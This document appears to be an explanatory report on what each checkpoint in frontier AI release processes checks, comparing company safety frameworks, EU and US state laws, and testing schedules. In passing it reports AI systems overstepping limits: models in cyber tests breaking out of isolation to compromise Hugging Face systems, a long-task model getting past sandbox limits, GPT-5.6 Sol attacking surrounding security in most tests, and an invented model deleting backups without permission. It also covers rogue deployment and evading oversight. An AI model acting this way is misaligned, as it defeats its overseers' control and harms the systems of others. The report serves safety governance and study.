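# What each checkpoint in a staged AI release process is responsible for checking

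## The stages of a model's life and the parts of a checkpoint

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, open access to a new model in steps. Researchers train it over months, other staff begin to work with it, selected outsiders try it, and the public comes last. A checkpoint is a point in this process at which someone must answer a stated question before work goes on. (Engineers also use the word for a copy of a model saved in the middle of training, for which "snapshot" is the clearer name.)

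Most of the rules for checkpoints are in frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which companies publish how they test for severe risks and what they do about them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such policies in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common risks in these policies are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

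### From plan to update

A hypothetical model, Larch, begins as a plan for how much computing power to use, what data to train on, and what purpose the model will serve. Nobody can access Larch yet, but its developer can already forecast its capabilities and decide not to build it if the developer couldn't protect it.

In pretraining, the developer's computers adjust Larch's weights, which are billions of numbers, until Larch is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Only the training team has access, unless someone steals the weights. The team saves snapshots during training, and a test result for one may not hold for the next.

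Reinforcement learning follows. Larch attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Larch learns at this stage to work as an agent, taking many actions in a row with software tools. Researchers are still the only people with access, but Larch can now act on anything its training environment connects to. That is one reason to put a checkpoint inside training itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

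The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, whether or not the company ever releases it. Engineers give Larch their code, and it may get access to the internet and to company systems. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says this stage usually lasts weeks or months. The guide also counts as internal use any released model that staff run with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker filters, so the stage does not end on release day. Its start is also hard to date, because a researcher who leaves Larch running experiments overnight is both studying the model and using it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that this unclear boundary between research and deployment can let systems already in use avoid legal duties.

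Limited release is the first external deployment, meaning that people outside the company can use the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, gated access (for approved users only) and hosted access, in which users send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the weights. Outside testers may also start work around this time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) observes that many get limited access to the model, little information about it and little time. Its scale of access runs from only sending prompts and reading the answers to examining the model's inner workings.

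At general release, any customer can use Larch, and the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. If the developer also publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy and train the refusals out of it, and nobody can recall those copies later.

Later updates reach everyone who already uses the model. Some replace the weights with a new snapshot. Others keep the same weights but add a tool or let Larch run longer without supervision, which can raise its practical abilities just as well.

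Companies themselves tend to divide the process into fewer stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has three: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next.

### The five parts of a checkpoint

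To understand what a checkpoint is responsible for, readers need to know which version of the model the company tested, what question the test was meant to answer, what evidence counts, who decides, and what happens if the answer is bad. The statement "We tested the model before release" is too vague to tell them all this. The following example gives these five facts for one checkpoint, an evaluation of Larch's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which its developer runs before release.

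| Part | Larch's cyber capability evaluation |
|---|---|
| Version tested | The snapshot meant for release, in a variant without refusal training or filters |
| Question | Can Larch, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step? |
| Evidence accepted | Results of hacking exercises on an isolated network, over many attempts and with ample computing time; the judgement of outside security specialists |
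| Who decides | A safety committee recommends; the chief executive decides |
| Action on a bad result | No release until stronger safeguards have passed a test of their own; tighter security around the weights at once |

The question in the table follows the wording of OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which explains in plain terms what the company means by "Critical" cyber capability. Critical is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger protection. In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

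The version matters because a model that refuses to hack will look like one that can't. Testers therefore remove the refusals and then try to bring out the model's full abilities with good tools, careful prompts, extra training and plenty of computing time, which is called elicitation. This is risky because it involves running the most dangerous variant of the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that OpenAI's models were in cyber tests with reduced safeguards when they broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

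Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that most evaluations set tasks easier than the real crime. If Larch fails the easier task, it would probably fail the harder one too, provided that the testers elicited its abilities well. A pass means only that the developer can no longer rule the danger out. It can also overstate Larch's ability, because the model may have memorised a similar exercise from its training data. As a remedy, the Carnegie piece describes a buffer, in which the developer strengthens its protections when results come near the threshold rather than waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

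In addition to test scores, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows evidence from outside research, expert advice, experience with other deployed models, monitoring after release and incident investigations.

Somebody has to make a judgment, however long the list is. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not good enough to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, so the person who signs off on Larch always accepts some uncertainty. Companies differ on how much is acceptable, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists the lack of consistent criteria as an unsolved question. Two chief executives could read the same results and decide differently, so it matters who makes the decision and whom that person must listen to.

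The fifth part, the consequence, is effective only if the company sets it before seeing the score. A developer that waits until afterward, with a launch date already scheduled, has a strong incentive to judge the score acceptable.

### Three questions that sound like one

People who ask whether a model is "safe" may be asking whether it can do serious harm, whether it tends to, or whether its safeguards prevent it. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do at its best. A behaviour evaluation measures what it tends to do without being instructed to, such as deceiving users, cheating on tasks or exceeding its permissions. Safeguards are all the measures that lower the chance of harm, including refusal training, filters, monitoring, access limits and security. The usual way to test them is red teaming, in which specialists play the attacker.

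Suppose that Larch completes 34 of 40 hacking exercises, which shows that it can do harm. The developer next reviews 5,000 ordinary coding sessions and finds that Larch never attacked a system uninvited. This is good evidence about Larch's tendencies, but it offers no protection against a customer who asks for an attack. So the developer adds filters, and a red team spends two weeks trying and failing to get help with an attack through the finished product. That result addresses the risk from customers. It does not cover an engineer inside the company whose copy of Larch runs without those filters, or a thief who has the weights and can train the refusals away.

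A second invented model, Alder, completes only 2 of the 40 exercises, so the cyber evaluation clears it. A staff member then asks Alder to free up space on a server, and it deletes backups it had no permission to touch, because that was the quickest way to finish. Alder's low score does limit the damage it could do by hacking, but deleting the backups took no hacking skill.

A checkpoint can also fail on the safeguard question alone. The Singapore Consensus describes a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. The flaw was in the safeguards, regardless of what the developer had measured about the model's knowledge.

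Each question calls for a different version of the model. Evaluators can measure ability best with the safeguards off. To test the safeguards, they need the whole product as customers will get it, including filters. Tendency is harder to test because the test should match the conditions of actual use, which differ between an engineer's overnight job and a customer's chat. Behaviour evaluations are also weakened by evaluation awareness, which means that a model that can tell it is being tested may act differently. The decision to release draws on all three answers, and the decider accepts or rejects the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards.

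### The if-then idea and the release date

The practice of tying a test result to a consequence dates from 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September of that year and credited the ideas of METR, then called ARC Evals, as the inspiration. METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) a week later. METR wanted every such policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. These are close to the five parts of a checkpoint, although METR's short list has no item for the version of the model under test.

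The Carnegie piece calls the underlying form an "if-then commitment": if a model has capability X, protection Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until it is. In the worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires that a determined user reliably fail to get that advice from the model and that a terrorist group be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot ensure both should not deploy the model or even store it.

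Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected dangerous models within a year or two could sign the same conditional promise as people who expected them never. The sceptics thought it would require little of them beyond the tests. The promise was also firmer than a promise to test. Anthropic drew this contrast in 2023. For its third safety level, it promised not to deploy a model if expert red teamers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse, whereas a weaker policy would have promised only to do the red teaming. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough and said they were no substitute for regulation.

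These early policies emphasized checks at release, by analogy with ordinary products. Carmakers run crash tests and drug companies run clinical trials before they sell anything, because the main danger is to the buyer. Anthropic compared its policy to the car and aviation industries' pre-market testing. According to the Carnegie piece, OpenAI's first framework allowed release only if a model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, but allowed development to continue at "high". The analogy fits well enough if most of the harm comes from malicious customers or from mass use.

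In 2023, METR already told developers who could not prevent misuse for bioweapons not to deploy a model, "including internally", and wanted strong security in place before anyone built such a model. But most attention that year went to release, and *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, January 2025) criticized that emphasis. A car in the factory endangers few people outside it, but METR argued that a powerful model on a company's servers is different because someone can steal it, an employee can misuse it, and the model can pursue unintended goals during training or while working for staff. A test just before release comes too late to address these dangers. Theft is the hardest danger to end. A company can stop internal use or withdraw a product, but existing weights remain worth stealing even if all training stops. METR still considered tests before release necessary,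 but asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier as well, at the latest before widespread use by staff.

When METR wrote this, outsiders knew little about what went on inside the companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggested that internal systems might run with fewer safety constraints than released ones, but called the idea speculative. Firmer evidence came from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the agents in use inside their companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This is a judgement about what could have happened, but it concerns models the companies were already using, possibly before any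 test timed to the release date.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of a model built for very long tasks exposed failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then let some staff back in. It cites the episode as a reason to start with limited, closely monitored use, which did allow it to catch the problem. The episode also supports METR's complaint, since the unwanted behaviour took place on real systems before any customer had the model.

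## What company frameworks and laws ask at each stage

At the end of 2026, company policies and laws still place most of their duties just before release. They differ more on the earlier stages. One company requires formal approval before staff use a risky model, while another must publish a written analysis some weeks after staff start using one.

The company frameworks are voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for the laws of California, New York and the European Union. Much of what those laws require is that a developer write, publish and follow a framework.

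### OpenAI: two thresholds and three stages

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three abilities: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by enabling a novice with basic training to produce a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones.

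In general, a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

OpenAI's requirements for a model rated High depend on the ability. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI must secure the model against theft during development and have safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For High cyber capability, it must also have safeguards against misalignment, meaning harm the model causes on its own initiative, before large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI requires this because a model that can get around isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. High self-improvement ability requires only security controls, although a model at that level may already be doing much of the company's research.

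The 2025 framework did not yet specify which safeguards would be enough for Critical models, so OpenAI promised to halt further development of any such model until it had specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, pointed out this gap at the time. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, and on 1 September it confirmed this. The 1 September announcement, which was about Astra alone, includes OpenAI's account of the safeguards that Critical capabilities require.

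OpenAI said on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. That revision does not seem to have appeared. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety documentation during training. Its three-stage account of 18 November describes current practice and does not replace the policy, so the April 2025 version appears to still be in force.

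That version also requires OpenAI to test every frontier model meant for external deployment, and any agent meant only for staff that substantially advances the frontier of capability. A significant change to a released model, such as publishing its weights, can trigger new testing. The rule is looser during training, when OpenAI selects a snapshot for testing if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

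Staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report and the planned protections into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews both and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings with each frontier release.

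According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI uses different protections at each of the three stages in its November account. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's alignment, its tendency to behave as its developers intend, so it trains frontier models without an internet connection and monitors everything they produce.

At internal deployment, the model leaves the isolated research environment and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before this step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour. It also installs the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that the public product will have.

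Before external deployment, OpenAI runs a larger set of tests and publishes a system card. Outsiders also test the most capable models. Once the public has access, the company also investigates suspicious users and can combine evidence from several accounts.

Safety reviews take place between stages, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release if the evidence falls short, 日本時事新聞 reports. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them.

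The November tests go well beyond the 2025 framework on internal use. They apply whenever a frontier model leaves isolation, while the framework's misalignment safeguards depend on High cyber capability and large-scale use. But the tests are a weaker commitment, because OpenAI can change a practice without amending its policy.

### Anthropic: reports on a calendar

Anthropic no longer ties its main safety report to model releases. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. The report covers what the models can do, how they tend to behave, what protections they have and how much risk remains. Anthropic must also explain why it believes the benefits justify that risk. System cards still accompany releases, but they do not have to give this overall judgement.

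Each Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, either through sabotage by a model with wide access to sensitive systems (which Anthropic calls high-stakes misalignment) or through automated research that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically.

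With only a calendar, a much stronger model could be in use for months before the next report. Anthropic therefore promises an extra analysis in two situations:

- It releases a model to the public that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed. It must then publish within 30 days.

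Suppose Larch were an Anthropic model that staff began using on 1 March. On 10 April the company determines that Larch could pose a much greater risk of sabotage than any earlier model. The analysis is due within 30 days of that determination, by 10 May, which is 70 days after internal use began. Because the company's own determination starts the 30 days, a slow assessment postpones the deadline. The rule for internal models, unlike the rule for public models, leaves out chemical and biological weapons. This omission makes sense if the main danger is a malicious customer, but less sense if someone steals the weights.

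Neither rule requires a published analysis before staff get access. The next Risk Report must discuss whether earlier decisions to deploy such models internally still seem reasonable. This can expose a bad decision, but only after the model has been in use.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide what it means for development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at any time.

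The first version of Anthropic's policy called for tests every three months, and the company admitted in 2024 that it had finished one round three days late. It found that the short interval led its teams to test often instead of improving the tests, so it extended the interval to six months. The policy still tied test results to specific protections at that time, but Anthropic loosened that tie in February 2026.

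### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in its original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This was a strict if-then commitment. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, replaced it with a narrower set of promises.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective-action problem. The danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do, so no single developer can prevent it alone. If one pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its influence on policy and its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. A unilateral pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not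 yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now separates the protections that Anthropic plans to maintain whatever its competitors do from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. For example, once AI can automate AI research, the industry recommendations include security strong enough to keep even a leading state's spies from stealing the model weights. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work and published Risk Reports, but it does not guarantee that level of security.

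Anthropic still commits to delay in two scenarios, both involving models past the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either scenario applies. In the most likely case, a close race against rivals with uneven safeguards, neither commitment applies. Anthropic may still choose to pause, as it made explicit in April 2026.

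Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the economics. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. An Anthropic insider who had expected some people to be upset published a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the day of the release. The essay points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also acknowledges that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

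The policy's changelog supports the critics on that point. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it wrote of "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Few readers would take that commitment to depend on what competitors did. However, the commitment was already softer in its details. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, did not require the company to shelve a model that needed stronger protections than it could immediately provide, as long as it promptly reduced the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime.

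Whether the collective-action argument succeeds depends on what rivals would do during a pause. If they are only weeks behind and would ignore it, the pause would add little safety. If it would put pressure on them or on governments, a company that rules it out in advance gives up some of that pressure. Anthropic's policy offers no evidence about which is more likely. Even without competition, a promise to stop at a threshold is also hard to apply if the company cannot tell whether a model has crossed it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it liked.

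### Google DeepMind: approval before the first outside use

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, requires Google DeepMind to assess a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before the model's first external deployment. This assessment, the framework's main test, compares the model with Critical Capability Levels, at which it could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds protections. Version 3.1 adds lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe.

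A small group of trusted testers may get the model without this assessment, but only if someone with authority inside Google first accepts the remaining risk, even assuming the model has reached one of the levels. If that level is a critical one, a safety case is also required, which is a structured argument that the deployment is acceptably safe.

Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of the same model only if that version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and the improvement could also undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To check this, staff compare snapshots after each round of post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and may run shorter versions of the danger tests.

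Since a model can improve between full assessments, Google uses what it calls early warning evaluations. It sets an alert threshold below each critical level, so that the alert should come before a model reaches that level. As an invented example, suppose Google expected Larch to gain 10 points on a cyber test before its next full assessment and put the critical level at 80. An alert threshold of 70 would leave just enough room for that gain. Real alerts may also draw on expert judgement.

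Work continues after an alert while Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response, usually stronger protections. If Google concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may raise the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if the test was too easy, but a company under commercial pressure could also use it to justify ignoring an alert.

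Google's rules for internal use depend on the type of danger. If people could misuse the model for weapons or cyberattacks, Google requires deployment safeguards only for external users. It considers background checks, access restrictions and similar controls sufficient for its own staff. If the danger comes from the model's own behaviour or its ability to speed up AI research, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before any "high-risk internal deployment" as well. The framework doesn't require these safeguards for further development in either case, although it does call for protecting the weights.

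Google also sets a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically reassesses the risk, including the risk from internal use. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

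OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks name the people or bodies responsible for deciding, whereas Google's assigns approval to "the appropriate governance function". An outsider cannot tell from Google's wording whether the person who approves a release is also responsible for its launch date.

All three companies let their rivals' conduct affect their own decisions. Google may consider its own release less risky if a similar, less protected model is available elsewhere. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, conclude that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than that competitor. Anthropic's board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

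### Meta, xAI and Amazon

Meta, one of the companies with published policies in METR's survey, restricts both development and release in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. It would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk level, and would keep a model at its high risk level within a limited research group until safeguards had reduced the risk. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 relies more on numerical limits for the product with its safeguards in place. For example, the system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted weapons information. This limit tests the safeguards and shows little about what the model could do without them. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, also from February 2025, calls for evaluations during training, before deployment and before major updates. It bars the release of a model above a critical threshold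 without adequate safeguards.

### What the laws add

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this category. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the first legal duty can arise during training. The act also requires developers to test these models, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

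The EU Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and the act still applies to companies that decline, as Meta did. Developers that sign the safety and security chapter promise to run lighter evaluations at points they choose during development, such as after a certain amount of training. They complete the full risk assessment before placing the model on the European market. By then they must normally also send the EU's AI Office a Model Report with the results and their reasons for accepting the remaining risk. They update the report if those reasons no longer hold, and usually at least every six months for their most capable models. A model that a company uses only for its own research may never reach the market, and so may never trigger the full assessment.

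California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, how it uses those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it protects unreleased weights. The law does not require any particular test. Before or at release, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Critical safety incidents must be reported within 15 days. These can occur before release, for example if a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that significantly raises catastrophic risk.

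New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The framework duty covers the developer's work as a whole, while the reporting duty applies only after an incident.

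The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An annual audit can reveal that a company ignored its own rules, but a model could go through training, internal use and release between two audits.

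If a law requires companies to follow their published frameworks, what it enforces depends on which document counts as the framework. OpenAI addresses California and EU requirements in its Frontier Governance Framework, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise covers SB 53 in a separate compliance document. A company could therefore break a promise in its more ambitious policy without necessarily breaking the law.

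A company's legal document can also be broader than its own framework. OpenAI's legal document covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a threshold far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to sway an election, although OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. But OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better remedy for manipulation than testing beforehand, so including this risk mainly adds a check after release. The legal document is narrower on internal deployment, where it covers only some cases in which a model might circumvent oversight.

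### The rules side by side

The table compares the main documents. "No stated duty" means a document sets no specific requirement for that stage, even if the company does more in practice. The California row includes the additions from New York and Illinois.

| Document | During training | Before internal use | Before external release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | High: security controls. Critical: safeguards as well, with a halt until OpenAI has specified them | High cyber: misalignment safeguards before large-scale use. Tests for agents that substantially advance the frontier | Capability tests. At High, adequate safeguards against misuse in biology, chemistry and cyber | New tests after significant changes. Review of safeguards that seem to be failing |
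| OpenAI, account of November 2026 | Isolation from the internet, and monitoring | Safety review, with tests of alignment and ease of monitoring | Safety review, further tests and a system card | Investigation of misuse and safeguard failures |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No stated duty to test. Delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors | No stated duty to publish before use. Analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | Risk Report every 3–6 months |
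| Google, version 3.1 | Security for weights at critical levels. No stated duty to have deployment safeguards | Misuse: no stated duty beyond baseline controls. Misalignment and AI research: approval before high-risk use | Capability assessment before the first external deployment, and approval of the remaining risk | New assessment if an improvement undermines the case for accepting the risk |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice to the Commission. Lighter tests at points the developer chooses | No stated duty specific to this stage | Full risk assessment and a Model Report | Incident reports and updated Model Reports |
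| California SB 53, with additions | No stated duty to test. The published framework must cover security of weights | No stated duty to test. The framework must cover internal use, and summaries of risk assessments go to the state | Transparency report | Incident reports within 15 days, or 72 hours in New York. Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |

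## Checks during training and before staff use a model

Early checks have less evidence to draw on than checks before release, because there is no model to test before a training run starts and only snapshots of a changing model during it. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training runs in 2026 while they improved their protections.

### Before a training run

Before training begins, Larch's developer can forecast how capable Larch will be, test whether a thief could steal the weights, and look for ways Larch could escape the isolated computers on which it will train.

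The developer bases the forecast on earlier models and small trial runs. If each doubling of computing power has raised scores on a hacking test by about four points, the developer can estimate what Larch will score at the end of the planned run. Developers can also use small runs to try out new training methods. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved and to check its safeguards.

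The developer uses a forecast to decide which protections to build. It has to secure the weights and isolate the training environment first. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes, which are sealed environments for running model-written code. It also separates risky work from the internet so that no single failure should open a path out. Engineers can test these barriers before the new model exists by having older models attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes such attacks, which the company's strongest models carried out as it prepared to resume frontier training in October 2026.

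OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety documentation for training set out how to decide whether the protections are good enough. According to 卜, in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team writes an argument that covers alignment training, isolation and live monitoring. Another staff member writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team must reply. The reviewers include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. This gives reviewers more power than OpenAI's framework does, where a committee recommends and the leadership decides. But all three reviewers work for the company that wants the model, and OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

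In November 2026, Anthropic gave a public example of a check before training. Its chief executive announced it in an essay, and StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. It therefore delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and the model's alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

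The essay calls six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the delay to have little effect on the pace of AI, because Anthropic's other research, and so most of the progress, continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group used a model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. This estimate covers only speed. If the extra weeks of security work prevent a theft of the weights, the delay will have been far more valuable than a three-day slowdown.

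None of these checks can establish how the finished model will behave, because that depends on what it learns in training. Earlier models are an unreliable guide. OpenAI's isolated environments had contained its older models partly because those models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits. The company's model for very long tasks often kept trying, and OpenAI found that it sometimes got past the limits.

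A new model can also behave better than the last. OpenAI simulated some of its hardest hacking exercises to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the model that followed it, never did. A developer that expected each new model to behave like the last would have trusted the long-running model too much and Astra too little.

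### Tests on snapshots

A full capability evaluation needs specialists and a lot of computing time, so during training it makes sense to run cheap automatic tests on snapshots of the model and save the full evaluation for when the results start to look worrying. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, also begins with low-cost tests and sets "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazardous ones.

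A snapshot can look weaker than it is. If Larch has not yet learned to use software tools, it may fail a hacking exercise even though it has learned every step. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, addressed this by giving the model extra training in the dangerous skill before testing it, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time. The framework called for these tests at least once per doubling of effective training compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The 2025 version relies on forecasts instead.

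The faster an ability grows, the closer together the tests must be. Suppose Larch becomes dangerous at a score of 80, the warning level is 70, and the developer expects four more points with each doubling of compute. In the worst case, a test finds Larch just under 70, which triggers no warning and leaves Larch about 10 points below the danger threshold. Larch would gain those points in two and a half doublings, when compute reaches about 5.7 times the amount used at that test. If the next test comes later than that, Larch could cross the threshold before the developer detects it.

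The table gives Larch's true ability at the next test, starting from that unlucky moment. At 80 or above, the test comes too late.

| Compute at the next test, relative to the last | Growth as forecast | Tests understate Larch's ability by 5 points | Growth twice as fast as forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 74 | 79 | 78 |
| 4 times | 78 | 83 | 86 |
| 8 times | 82 | 87 | 94 |

Testing at every doubling gives a warning in time in all three cases, but with only a point or two to spare in the last two. Testing at every fourfold increase works only if the forecast is right and the testers bring out everything Larch can do. Training also continues during testing. If total compute grows by 20% before the results arrive, the longest safe interval shrinks from a 5.7-fold increase to about 4.7-fold.

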